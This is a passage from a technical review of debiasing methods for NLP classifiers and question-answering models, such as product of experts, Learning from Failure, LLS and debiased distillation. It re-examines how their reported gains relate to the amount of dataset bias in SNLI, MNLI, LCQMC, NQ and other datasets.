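Product of experts changes the loss itself. Let m(k) and b(k) be the probabilities that the main model and the bias model give to label k, and let y be the right label. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, set out the two losses side by side. In this notation they are

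plain loss = −ln m(y)

product-of-experts loss = −ln( m(y) b(y) / sum over all labels of m(k) b(k) )

If the bias model is already trained and held fixed, only the main model learns from this loss. The table shows an example with two labels, where the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.7. The last column is the size of the gradient, which is how strongly the example pushes up the main model's score for the right label.

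| Bias model's probability for the right label | Joint probability | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (aligned) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (uninformative) | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 (conflicting) | 0.21 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

In the middle row, b is the same for both labels and cancels out of the fraction, so the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, as in plain training. The same holds for any number of labels, as He and colleagues show. At the other extreme, an example has a gradient of zero when the bias model is certain and right about it.

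Clark and colleagues justify the product with the same independence assumption as in the two-feature calculation. At p = 0.95, the bias model supplies the cue's odds of 19 to 1. The joint prediction is then best when the main model supplies the real feature's odds of 9 to 1, so training doesn't push the main model to learn the cue as well. The correction shrinks smoothly as the bias weakens. At p = 0.6, the bias model supplies odds of only 1.5 to 1, and training differs little from plain training.

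This depends on two conditions. The first is that the labels are about equally common. Otherwise, the bias model favors the common label even when its cue is useless. If 90% of the examples have the same label, a bias model with a useless cue always gives that label odds of 9 to 1. The main model then doesn't learn those odds, so it predicts the rare label too often when used alone. The full derivation divides by the label frequencies to prevent this. Clark and colleagues omit the division, partly because the labels in MNLI are balanced and partly because they want to remove the label frequencies in one of their other tasks.

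The bias model must also be about equally reliable on all examples with the cue. To test what happens when it is not, Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the training examples the token matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. A second token at the end marked which case applied, but the bias model saw only the first. In the random cases the main model should have given the token's label a probability of 33%, but it gave 22.5%. Product of experts had trained it to cancel the bias model's mistaken confidence, which created a reverse bias in the unbiased part of the data.

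Their remedy, learned-mixin, multiplies ln b by a factor that the main model computes for each example. A factor of 0 gives plain training and a factor of 1 gives the ordinary product. The model learned a factor of about 0 for the random tokens and 1.9 for the others, and the 22.5% rose to 34.5%. On other data, the model sometimes set the factor to 0 for every example and learned the cue itself, so Clark and colleagues add a penalty to discourage this.

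### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), a method by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side and gives both the full input. To steer the first network, the bias model, towards the cue, LfF multiplies the gradient of each example by the probability that this network already gives to the right label, raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.7, an example with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 20%. This weighting reinforces whatever the network learns early.

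The second network, the one that LfF keeps, learns from the ordinary loss multiplied by

weight = CE_b / (CE_b + CE_d)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the probability given to the right label. The subscript b stands for the bias network and d for the debiased one. If both do equally well on an example, its weight is 0.5. The following values are invented, with the debiased network at a probability of 0.7 throughout:

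| Example | Bias network's probability for the right label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Many cues: aligned | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Many cues: conflicting | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Few cues: typical neutral example | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Few cues: unusual neutral example | 0.30 | 0.77 |

In the first two rows, LfF works as intended. Aligned examples are easy, and in the usual benchmarks they are also the large majority, so the bias network learns the cue. Kuang and colleagues argue that being the majority matters as much as being easy. When most examples are neutral, the cue lowers the loss on only a few examples, and the bias network has to learn the task itself to lower it on the rest. It then does well on typical neutral examples, so LfF reduces their weight, even though these examples best teach the task without interference from a cue.

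The damage probably comes from weighting examples unevenly, since a low weight shared by all examples would only slow training down. Typical examples get low weights, while ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled ones get high weights, even if no cue makes them difficult. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights on a version of Colored MNIST in which only one of the ten colours was tied to a digit, and found that neutral examples did get low weights. When the data had no bias, LfF was 24 points less accurate than plain training.

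Their remedy supports this explanation. They cut the images into patches and shuffle the patches, but only for the bias network. This destroys a digit's shape but preserves its colour, so the bias network can still learn the cue but has difficulty learning the task. With this change, the weights of the neutral examples rose considerably. For text, they shuffle the words.

### Methods that fade out and methods that misfire

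When there is no bias to correct, a debiasing method can turn into plain training, or it can still change the training and make the model worse. LLS turns into plain training because its weights come from biased words, so few weights change when there are few such words. LfF can make the model worse because its weights depend on how easily a network learns each example, and every dataset has easy and hard examples.

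Retraining a model on forgotten examples has the same weakness. In Du and colleagues' experiments, BERT forgot 6.5% of the training examples in LCQMC and 10% of those in SNLI, even though their word counts classed 41% of LCQMC examples as biased and only 5% of SNLI examples. The amount of forgetting evidently depends on more than the number of biased words.

How much product of experts changes training on lightly biased data depends on the bias model. A bias model that sees only one cue can predict little when that cue is uninformative, but a small model that sees the whole input will learn some of the task on any dataset. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a small model of this kind, TinyBERT, so that they didn't have to identify the cue beforehand. TinyBERT has 4 million parameters and classified 67% of MNLI's development examples correctly, compared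 with 84% for the main model, BERT-base.

There was good evidence that TinyBERT had learned cues. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, mostly with high word overlap. But these were its most confident mistakes, probably less than 1% of all its mistakes, and many of the others may have nothing to do with known cues. Training with TinyBERT as the bias model raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 27% to 56% and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%.

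Sanh and colleagues then tried larger bias models, keeping the dataset and the product-of-experts formula the same. With a bias model of 41 million parameters, the main model was right on 97% of HANS's non-entailment examples but only 3% of its entailment examples. Its MNLI accuracy fell to 28%, which is worse than guessing. Product of experts failed here because the bias model was too good at the task. Most examples produced almost no gradient, so the main model learned from the few that still did.

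He and colleagues found a milder form of this on SNLI, using the same product. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.8% to 89.8% when the bias model was given only the hypothesis, and to 84.7% when the bias model was given all the words of both sentences but not their order. They point out that a sentence's words reveal a good deal about its meaning, so the second bias model also captured useful information. When they instead deleted the examples that this second model got right, BERT's accuracy fell to 35.8%, barely better than guessing.

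Keeping some plain training can limit the harm. Sanh and colleagues added the plain loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss. This raised MNLI accuracy back to 83.3% but lowered accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 56% to 41%.

### When every example is aligned

In the two-feature calculation, the possible gain on conflicting examples stays at 90 points as p rises to 1. The methods cannot achieve this gain all the way to p = 1, because they learn from conflicting examples, which become scarcer as p rises. Under Clark and colleagues' weights, n examples with the cue have a total weight of 2p(1 − p)n. This is 36% of the total weight for an uninformative cue at p = 0.9, 4% at p = 0.99 and 0% at p = 1.

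If every training example is aligned, a model that follows the cue makes no mistakes however the examples are weighted, so reweighting does not push it away from the cue. Group DRO cannot raise the weight of a combination of label and cue that never occurs. In product of experts, a perfect bias model leaves the main model with a gradient of zero on every example. He et al. confirm that at a cheating rate of 1, all their models perform at chance on the test set, with or without debiasing.

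The problem begins before that point, when few examples contradict the bias. Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test with 20,000 MNLI examples. If the inserted cue is right 90% of the time, 2,000 examples contradict it, and at 99% only 200 do. They describe this as a "few-shot regime", in which product of experts also loses accuracy. Accuracy falls because there is too little useful data, even if the model hasn't learned the cue. He and colleagues found the same effect using an ideal bias model that isolates the inserted cue perfectly. The main model then learns only from examples whose labels the cue does not give away, and its accuracy still falls when few of these are left.

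Labelling errors make this worse. Suppose the cue matches the true label in all of 10,000 examples, but annotators have mislabelled 1% of them. The data then appear to contain 100 conflicting examples, all of which are labelling errors. A method that emphasises conflicting examples would emphasise these errors in training.

The training set does not contain the missing information, so He and colleagues suggest collecting more data or altering existing examples. Pagliardini and colleagues use unlabelled examples from a different source, in which the cue and the real feature may not occur together. They first train one model in the ordinary way, and it usually learns the simplest feature. A second model must fit the same training labels but disagree with the first model on the unlabelled examples, which forces it to use a different feature. This may not be the real feature, so choosing between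 the two models still requires some labelled examples from the new source.

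## Results on four text classification datasets

Du and colleagues tested Less-Learn-Shortcut (LLS), which down-weights examples with biased words, on four training datasets in which 0.25% to 95% of examples are biased. The gain was smallest on the dataset with the smallest share of biased examples, and they conclude that LLS does not suit relatively unbiased data. Their results support only a narrower claim, because the gains on the other three datasets do not rise with the share of biased examples, and the dataset that looks almost unbiased contains a strong cue that word counts do not detect.

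### The gains

Du and colleagues used SNLI, MNLI (short for MultiNLI), LCQMC and ChnSentiCorp, a Chinese sentiment dataset with only 9,600 training texts. They trained three pretrained language models, BERT-base, RoBERTa-large and Baidu's ERNIE 1.0, but report only BERT results for MNLI. Each accuracy is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

The last three columns of the table give the gain from LLS on an adversarial test set, in percentage points.

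| Training data | Biased words | Biased examples | Adversarial test | BERT | ERNIE | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.22% | 0.25% | HANS | +0.23 | – | – |
| SNLI | 2.96% | 4.84% | HANS | +1.62 | +2.17 | +0.57 |
| LCQMC | 27.24% | 41.15% | DuQM | +1.21 | +1.57 | +1.32 |
| ChnSentiCorp | 14.05% | 95.11% | SENTI_robust | +1.74 | +0.73 | +0.85 |

The ChnSentiCorp row uses LLS_d, a reduced version that scores words by their biased degree alone. It leaves out word frequency and the word-overlap rule, which doesn't apply to sentiment analysis because each example is a single text.

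LLS did little harm on ordinary test data. On the SNLI test set, accuracy changed by at most 0.12 points. On the LCQMC test set, it rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points. This is odd because a model that stops using a useful cue should do slightly worse on data like its training data. Most of the rise comes from the word-overlap rule. Without that rule, the change was between −0.02 and +0.26 points. The LCQMC test set also differs somewhat from the training set. Half of its pairs are matches, compared with 58% in training, and only 26% contain a biased word.

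Du and colleagues write that LLS improves performance on all three of their question-matching test sets, but they report gains on all three only for RoBERTa. With LLS, BERT's score fell by 0.15 points and ERNIE's by 0.04 on the third set, OPPO, which consists of 10,000 question pairs from a dialogue application.

The gains on DuQM also need careful interpretation, because a model that always answered "non-match" would score 72.3%, more than BERT scores with plain training (68.0%) or with LLS (69.2%). Answering "non-match" more often could therefore raise BERT's score even if it relied on particular words as much as before. OPPO has almost the same share of non-matches, and LLS barely changed accuracy there. This is some evidence that the DuQM gains don't come from more "non-match" answers, but not enough to rule it out.

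### Whether the models use biased words

LLS makes sense only if models rely on biased words. Du and colleagues checked this on question matching, first by varying the order of the training data. When a model received all the biased examples first, its loss fell faster than with a random order, then rose slightly when the other examples began. When the biased examples came last, the loss fell more slowly until they began, then faster. All three models showed the same pattern.

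Biased examples are evidently easier to learn, but the biased words may not be the only reason. Most biased words in LCQMC are associated with non-matches, and non-matching pairs that share few words may be easy to learn anyway.

A second check used LIME, which estimates how much each word in an input contributes to a prediction by fitting a simple model to the large model's behaviour around that input. Biased words were among the four highest contributors about 80% of the time on the LCQMC test set and DuQM, and 68% of the time on OPPO. These rates are well above chance, although chance is high because the pairs are short. A word picked at random would be in the top four about 36% of the time in the LCQMC test set, where pairs average 11 words, and about 42% of the time in DuQM and OPPO, where they average between 9 and 10.

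A large contribution could also be legitimate, since a rare word may be what distinguishes two questions. Du and colleagues therefore tested whether biased words push predictions towards the label they are associated with. They compared the models' tendency to predict a biased word's label when that word had the highest LIME score with the tendency on all test examples containing biased words. On DuQM, the tendency was about 7 points higher for words associated with non-matches and 6 points higher for words associated with matches. On OPPO, it was 26 points higher for words associated with matches, but this figure comes from only about 160 examples per model.

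The results varied. On the LCQMC test set, words that point to matches made almost no difference. On OPPO, words that point to non-matches seemed to have a slight effect opposite to the one expected. Du and colleagues suspected that word overlap was interfering, because models tend to treat pairs with many shared words as matches, so they repeated the comparison on nearly identical OPPO pairs. Among pairs at an edit distance of 1 or less, the tendency to predict a non-match was 8.6 points higher when a biased word contributed most. At a distance of up to 5, the difference shrank to 2.2 points.

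So the models seem to use biased words in question matching, though not always, and they use them together with other cues. Du and colleagues did not run these checks on the other three training sets.

### Whether one threshold fits all four datasets

The table's comparison of biased-word shares across tasks is fair only if "biased word" means the same thing in each row. Du and colleagues state thresholds for question matching (at least 3 examples and a biased degree of at least 0.8) but not for inference or sentiment analysis.

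The shares of biased words for inference are so small that the definition may be stricter there. Only 202 of the 101,705 words in MNLI's vocabulary are biased, which is 0.20%, slightly below the 0.22% in the paper. In ordinary text, roughly one in twelve distinct words occurs exactly three times, which would be about 8,500 words in MNLI. With three equally common labels, 11% of these would have all three occurrences under one label by chance, so this group alone would contain over 900 biased words.

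But this estimate treats occurrences as independent, and rare words in MNLI premises tend to occur once under each label. This dependence could explain much of the shortfall without any change in the thresholds.

The 202 biased words in MNLI appear in 993 examples, or about 5 examples per word. Unless many of those examples contain several biased words, the minimum frequency used to define a biased word cannot have been much above 5. The definition could still have been stricter in requiring a higher minimum biased degree, such as 0.9. The 0.25% for MNLI and the 41% for LCQMC may therefore not be directly comparable, and even with identical thresholds, the structure of inference data lowers the share of examples that contain biased words.

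### No steady rise from 5% to 95%

The share of biased examples rises from SNLI to LCQMC to ChnSentiCorp, almost twentyfold overall, but the gains from debiasing don't rise consistently with it. BERT gains 1.62, 1.21 and 1.74 points respectively, ERNIE's gain falls at each step, and RoBERTa's is highest on LCQMC. The gains don't rise consistently with the share of biased words either. SNLI has by far the smallest share of the three, but ERNIE gains the most on it.

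Du and colleagues also ran two other debiasing methods on these datasets. One reweights examples with a separately trained bias model, following Clark and colleagues and later work. The other trains the model a second time on the examples it forgot during the first round. The table shows each method's gain on the adversarial test, averaged over the three models.

| Method | SNLI (5% biased) | LCQMC (41%) | ChnSentiCorp (95%) |
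|---|---|---|---|
| LLS, full version | +1.45 | +1.37 | – |
| LLS_d | +1.09 | +0.78 | +1.11 |
| Reweighting with a bias model | +0.18 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Retraining on forgotten examples | +2.26 | +0.88 | +0.64 |

Only the bias-model method does better on both of the more biased datasets than on SNLI. Its low average on SNLI comes largely from RoBERTa, which lost 1.17 points. Retraining on forgotten examples shows the opposite trend. It raised BERT's score on HANS by 3.80 points, more than twice the gain from LLS.

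Du and colleagues explain that small models forget many examples in a large dataset such as SNLI, and so have more to gain from a second round. RoBERTa's results fit this explanation, since it forgot fewer SNLI examples than BERT (37,466 against 55,696) and gained only 0.34 points. Du and colleagues also attribute the method's weak results on ChnSentiCorp to a lack of forgotten examples. BERT did forget only 1,154 examples there, but that is 12% of the dataset, a larger share than in SNLI.

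Gains are hard to compare across columns because each column uses a different test, so a point on DuQM is not equivalent to a point on HANS. Measuring the share of the plain model's errors that LLS removed partly corrects for this. For BERT, that share is about 4% on DuQM, 4% on HANS after training on SNLI, and 5% on SENTI_robust, so the gains still don't follow the amount of bias. The comparison is also limited because the length of ChnSentiCorp's texts inflates its share of biased examples.

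Another problem is that differences of half a point between the datasets could easily be random variation. Du and colleagues report that their improvements pass a paired t-test at the 5% level, but they don't give the spread between seeds. If the test compared three pairs of runs, a gain of 1.62 points would pass only if the three individual gains had a standard deviation below about 0.65. HANS scores usually vary far more than that. When Rajaee and colleagues trained models on MNLI with three seeds, the HANS scores had a spread of 1.7 points for BERT and 3.4 for RoBERTa-base.

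### The lightly biased dataset

The claim that LLS does not suit lightly biased data depends on the MNLI row, which covers one dataset and one model. SNLI is the best available comparison because both rows use BERT and HANS. The gain was 1.62 points on SNLI and 0.23 on MNLI.

Even this contrast depends on the version of the method. With LLS_d, BERT gained 0.39 points after training on MNLI and 0.53 after training on LCQMC, although LCQMC has more than 160 times the share of biased examples. RoBERTa gained only 0.21 points on SNLI with the same version. With the version that adds word frequency but not the overlap rule, BERT lost 0.02 points on MNLI. Since LLS changes the weight of so few MNLI examples, the MNLI values probably reflect chance more than the method.

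Du and colleagues are therefore right that LLS has little to offer on MNLI, but this doesn't mean that MNLI is nearly unbiased. After plain training on MNLI, BERT scored 84.22% on the ordinary test data but only 52.01% on HANS, about what a model that relies on word overlap would score. Du and colleagues don't report the two halves of HANS separately, but in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, plain BERT was right on 98.5% of the entailment half. If the same was true here, BERT was right on only about 5.5% of the non-entailment half.

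McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the original HANS experiments. BERT got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

Word counts can't detect this cue because it is a relation between two sentences, and no single word in these pairs has to favour entailment. Yet the cue is strong by Du and colleagues' standard. By McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI, full overlap would have a biased degree of 0.89 if it were a word. The narrower cases are even more one-sided. For example, when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, 1,274 examples are entailments and 72 are not, which gives 0.95.

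Examples with full overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training data. Counting full overlap as a biased feature would more than triple MNLI's share of biased examples, but the share would still look negligible. The share would also rank the two inference datasets in the wrong order for HANS. SNLI is about 19 times as biased as MNLI by word counts, but BERT did better on HANS after plain training on SNLI (57.71%) than on MNLI (52.01%).

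If MNLI really had too little bias to correct, other debiasing methods should fail on it as well. Rajaee and colleagues tried several, again with BERT and three seeds:

| Training on MNLI | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 epochs | 84.2% | 63.9% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
| Plain, 20 epochs | 83.4% | 65.8% | 99.0% | 32.6% |
| Retraining on forgotten examples | 82.7% | 73.8% | 91.8% | 55.9% |
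| Product of experts | 80.0% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 62.2% |

Retraining on forgotten examples gained 9.9 points on HANS, far more than any method gained in Du and colleagues' experiments. Product of experts gained 3.0 points, the average of a 33-point gain on the non-entailment half and a 27-point loss on the entailment half. RoBERTa-base gained 5.6 and 3.7 points with the two methods. These gains came with losses of 1.5 to 4.2 points on MNLI itself.

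Rajaee and colleagues used a very simple model, which averages the word embeddings of each sentence, to find the roughly 66,000 forgotten examples, and then trained BERT further on them. Only 782 of these were non-entailments with full overlap, which contradict the overlap cue, and BERT still scored 71.7% on HANS when they were removed. Counting the examples that conflict with this cue would therefore not have predicted the gain.

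The plain BERT models in the two papers differ by 12 points on HANS (52.0% and 63.9%), although both were trained on MNLI. The gap must come from differences in how they were trained, perhaps the number of epochs or the batch size. It is several times larger than any gain from LLS, so a gain of one or two points on HANS is weak evidence about the role of the training data.

### A 2026 experiment on SNLI

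In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, on all 549,367 SNLI training examples. The bias model had the same architecture but received only the hypothesis.

Despite the title, the method does not multiply the predictions of two models. It gives each example a weight:

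weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + a small constant)

Here c is the highest probability that the bias model gives to any label. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so a conflicting example loses as much weight as an aligned one if the bias model is equally confident about both. In this respect the method is closer to LLS than to product of experts.

With reweighting, accuracy on the SNLI test set fell from 89.30% to 89.10%. To measure reliance on cues, Mathew counted how often the main model gave the same answer as the bias model. This agreement fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect model would agree with the bias model only when the bias model is right, which is 45.80% of the time. Plain training therefore produced about 4 points more agreement than a perfect model would have, and reweighting removed that excess.

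Elsewhere the paper gives the bias model's accuracy as 57.7%, which cannot be correct if all the figures refer to the same test set. Two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the examples must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of them. The paper also lists example weights of 2.74 and 0.27 for bias-model confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, a ratio of about 10, but the formula gives a ratio of less than 4. These errors make it hard to trust small differences in the results.

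The largest reported gain is on 150 SNLI test examples that contain a negation word and in which at least half of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or by about six examples. The negation word suggests contradiction, which is the wrong label for 108 of the 150. Debiasing training should help most on such examples, but a difference of six could be due to chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

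Mathew used only SNLI and did not vary how biased it was. The paper includes a plot for different values of the exponent in the weight formula, but the plot is labeled as simulated. Also, the exponent controls how strongly the method corrects for bias, not how much bias the data contain.

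## Results on five question-answering datasets

Wu and colleagues trained BERT separately on five question-answering datasets and tested every model on the same six unseen test sets, which makes the gains easier to compare than those in text classification. Debiasing training helped most on the dataset with the largest share of heavily biased examples, and one of their two methods did not help at all on the dataset with the smallest share. The three datasets in between do not fit this pattern. Part of the gain also probably comes from a training technique that does not target bias.

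The five training sets each contain between 62,000 and 104,000 questions. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia for SQuAD and HotpotQA, and about news articles for NewsQA. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with snippets from the web. The test sets cover scientific articles (BioASQ), film plots (DuoRC), exams (RACE) and textbooks (TextbookQA), plus two other kinds of questions about Wikipedia (DROP and RelationExtraction).

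The scores are for exact matches, so an answer counts only if it starts and ends in the right place. The out-of-domain gain is the average over the six test sets. The in-domain gain is measured on held-out questions from the same source as the training data.

### From bias models to training weights

Wu and colleagues first train an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, on the dataset. They then use knowledge distillation, in which a second BERT model, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for where the answer starts and ends. Distillation can help even without debiasing, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other answers were plausible.

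The four bias models (question word only, no question, most similar sentence, shallow network) determine which examples count less. Each gives every example a bias weight, which is the probability it assigns to the right position, or 0 if its first choice is wrong. Wu and colleagues multiply this weight by a scaling factor for the whole dataset:

scaling factor = 1 − (exact match of the bias model) / (exact match of the teacher)

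The combined weight of an example is the smallest of its four products. If any bias model gets the example wrong, the combined weight is 0 and the student trains on the example as usual.

The scaling factor weakens the correction when a bias is common, because down-weighting every example the bias model gets right would then remove much of what the student could learn. In four of the five datasets, at least one bias model is right on more than half of the examples. In NQ, the bias model given only the most similar sentence answers 51.0% of the examples correctly, and plain BERT scores 63.7% on held-out questions. If the teacher does about as well on the training data, the scaling factor is 1 − 51.0/63.7 = 0.20, and no example in NQ can have a combined weight above 0.20. In NewsQA, where the strongest bias model is right on only 17.4%, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.65.

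Multi-bias weighted loss (Mb-WL) multiplies an example's loss by 1 minus the combined weight. Multi-bias confidence regularisation (Mb-CR), which builds on an earlier method by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, instead makes the teacher less confident. It raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power of 1 minus the combined weight and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher gives the right starting word a probability of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 100 other words. With a combined weight of 0.2, Mb-WL reduces the example's loss by a fifth, while Mb-CR trains the student to give the right word a probability of only 70%. With a weight of 0.9, Mb-CR would lower that target to 2%.

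### The gains and the amount of bias

The table shows the share of training examples that all four bias models answer correctly, the share that at least one answers correctly, and the out-of-domain gain in exact-match points.

| Training data | All four | At least one | Mb-CR | Mb-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 23.2% | 64.8% | +2.36 | +1.72 |
| HotpotQA | 6.9% | 74.5% | +0.40 | +0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2% | 58.1% | +0.82 | +0.75 |
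| SQuAD | 3.4% | 61.9% | +0.76 | +0.69 |
| NewsQA | 1.0% | 31.8% | −0.10 | +0.49 |

Wu and colleagues hypothesise that debiasing will not help if most of the training examples are unbiased, since a model trained on them will not be biased. They take the NewsQA results as confirmation. The results on NQ and NewsQA fit the hypothesis, at least with Mb-CR. But with Mb-WL, the gain on NewsQA is only 0.08 points smaller than on HotpotQA, even though HotpotQA has more than twice the share of examples with at least one bias.

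A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The rank correlation between the gain and the "all four" share is 0.7, and between the gain and the "at least one" share it is 0.3. These values are the same for both methods because ranking the five datasets by gain gives the same order for each. Five datasets are very few for such a comparison. Even if the gain were unrelated to the "all four" share, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur in 14 of the 120 possible orders, or 12% of the time.

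The correlations vary even more when each bias model is taken separately. The correlation is 0.9 for the share of examples that a model can answer from the question word alone, 0.9 for the share it can answer without the question, and 0.1 for the share it can answer from the most similar sentence. With this many shares to compare, one is likely to correlate strongly by chance.

The gains on the middle three datasets are also too close together to rank with confidence. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs. RACE has only 674 test questions, and four of the other sets have about 1,500 each. If only one of the two models, plain or debiased, is right on a fifth of the questions, the choice of test questions alone gives the average gain a standard error of about 0.5 points. The gains on NQ are well above that, but the difference between the gains on HotpotQA and TriviaQA is not. The gains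 also vary widely between test sets. After training on SQuAD, Mb-CR gained 2.7 points on DuoRC and lost 2.8 on BioASQ.

### How much comes from distillation

Plain training in these experiments uses no teacher, so every gain in the table combines the effects of distillation and the bias weights. Wu and colleagues do not report results for distillation alone, but they did remove it from Mb-WL on NQ, training on the correct answers with the same example weights. The out-of-domain gain fell from +1.72 to −0.23 points, but a gain of about 0.6 points remained on the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers.

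Distillation probably matters even more on the other four datasets. An example keeps its full weight unless all four bias models are right about it, so the student learns from roughly 93% to 99% of the examples by ordinary distillation. HotpotQA may get even less correction than one would expect from its 6.9%. The most-similar-sentence model answers 56.5% of its training examples correctly, slightly more than plain BERT's 55.5% on held-out questions. The teacher surely does better than that on its own training data, but the scaling factor for this bias must still be small, and the smallest product determines the combined weight. This could explain why HotpotQA gained so little despite having the highest "at least one" share.

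The in-domain results also suggest that something besides debiasing affects accuracy. Mb-CR improved in-domain accuracy on all five datasets, by between 0.14 points (NewsQA) and 1.29 points (NQ), although losing a useful cue should slightly lower it. Ranking the datasets by these gains gives the same order as ranking them by their "all four" share. The in-domain gains therefore match the amount of bias more closely than the other results do, but removing a cue does not readily explain them.

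Wu and colleagues also trained one model on all five datasets, with a separate teacher for each. Out-of-domain scores rose by 1.14 points with Mb-CR and 1.28 with Mb-WL. Among the five in-domain tests, NewsQA gained the most, 3.8 points with Mb-CR, although it is the least biased dataset. Plain training on the mixture had scored 4.4 points lower on NewsQA than training on NewsQA alone, so the specialised teacher probably made up most of that loss.

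Distillation without debiasing can produce large gains on these test sets. Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022), in *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?*, used it to train BERT-base on five datasets at a time and raised the average F1 score on the same six test sets by 3.1 points. The two gains are not directly comparable, because their teacher, BERT-large, had three times as many parameters as the student, while Wu and colleagues use no larger model. Still, comparing Wu and colleagues' method only with plain training can't show how much of its gain comes from debiasing.

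### Treating one bias at a time

Wu and colleagues also tried correcting for a single bias on NQ. The next table gives the gain over plain training, calculated from the differences they report.

| Bias treated | Share of NQ | Mb-CR, in-domain | Mb-CR, out-of-domain | Mb-WL, in-domain | Mb-WL, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar sentence | 51.0% | −5.34 | +0.29 | +0.58 | +1.03 |
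| Question word | 47.5% | −2.59 | +1.56 | +0.49 | +0.71 |
| Shallow network | 38.7% | −2.82 | +1.50 | +1.70 | +1.04 |
| No question | 38.5% | −0.95 | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.77 |
| All four | 23.2% | +1.29 | +2.36 | +1.24 | +1.72 |

Correcting only for the most-similar-sentence bias, the most common of the four in NQ, lowered Mb-CR's in-domain score by 5.34 points. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues used the original form of confidence regularisation, without the combined weight. The correction then applies to about half of the training examples, and wherever the bias model is confident, the student is trained to spread its probability almost evenly across the possible answers. Correcting for the less common biases lowered the score less, though the size of the drop did not strictly follow how common each bias was.

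The in-domain loss in performance depends on the method as well as the bias. Mb-WL gained slightly in-domain even when it treated only the most-similar-sentence bias, perhaps because it makes the student learn less from biased examples rather than teaching it vaguer answers. Debiased focal loss, which Wu and colleagues ran on NQ with the same four sets of bias weights, gained 0.66 points in-domain and 0.36 out-of-domain. On NQ alone, the out-of-domain gain ranges from 0.29 to 2.36 points depending on the method and the biases treated, almost as wide a range as Mb-CR shows across the five datasets.

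The scaling factor did not always help either. Removing it lowered Mb-CR's out-of-domain gain by 1.34 points but raised Mb-WL's by 0.38 points.

Correcting for one bias can also make a model rely more on others. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on SQuAD and corrected for one cue at a time. To measure reliance on a cue, they split the validation questions by a feature such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, and compared the model's accuracy on the two parts. With all three methods they tried, reliance on the other cues increased on average. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) attributes this problem, known as the Whac-a-Mole effect, to correcting only some of the shortcuts in a dataset.

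### When the test set rewards the same cue

Debiasing should not help, even on heavily biased training data, if the cue also works in the test set. Wu and colleagues add this condition based on results from RelationExtraction, a set of synthetic questions about short Wikipedia texts. Their most-similar-sentence model, trained on NQ, answered 57.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 15% to 26% on the other five test sets. The question word alone was enough to answer 30.2% correctly, compared with 6% to 13% on the other sets.

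The results on RelationExtraction were correspondingly poor. After training on NQ, Mb-CR gained 0.3 points on RelationExtraction, compared with 1.5 to 3.9 points on the other evaluation sets. Across all five training sets, Mb-CR raised the RelationExtraction score twice and lowered it three times, while Mb-WL lowered it every time, by up to 2.2 points.

These results fit the condition but don't establish it. Texts in RelationExtraction average 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a sentence, so a model given only the sentence most similar to the question often gets the whole text. Its high score may therefore reflect ordinary reading comprehension more than reliance on a cue. RelationExtraction is also the easiest of the six sets for plain BERT trained on NQ, which scores 63.7% there and at most 35% on the others. Dividing a bias model's score by plain BERT's shrinks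 the difference between RelationExtraction and the other sets. The question-word model reaches 47% of plain BERT's score on both RelationExtraction and DROP, but Mb-CR gained 2.2 points on DROP.

Sultan and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt, which is that scores on RelationExtraction may simply be hard to improve. Their distillation did not address bias, yet it showed the same pattern as Mb-CR trained on NQ, with the smallest gain on RelationExtraction (0.8 points of F1) and the second smallest on BioASQ.

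Niu and Zhang (2021) note in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* that many debiasing methods assume the test data differ greatly from the training data or even reverse their pattern. If "yes" is the more common answer in training, for example, these methods in effect assume that "no" will be more common in testing. They lose accuracy when the test data follow the same pattern as the training data.

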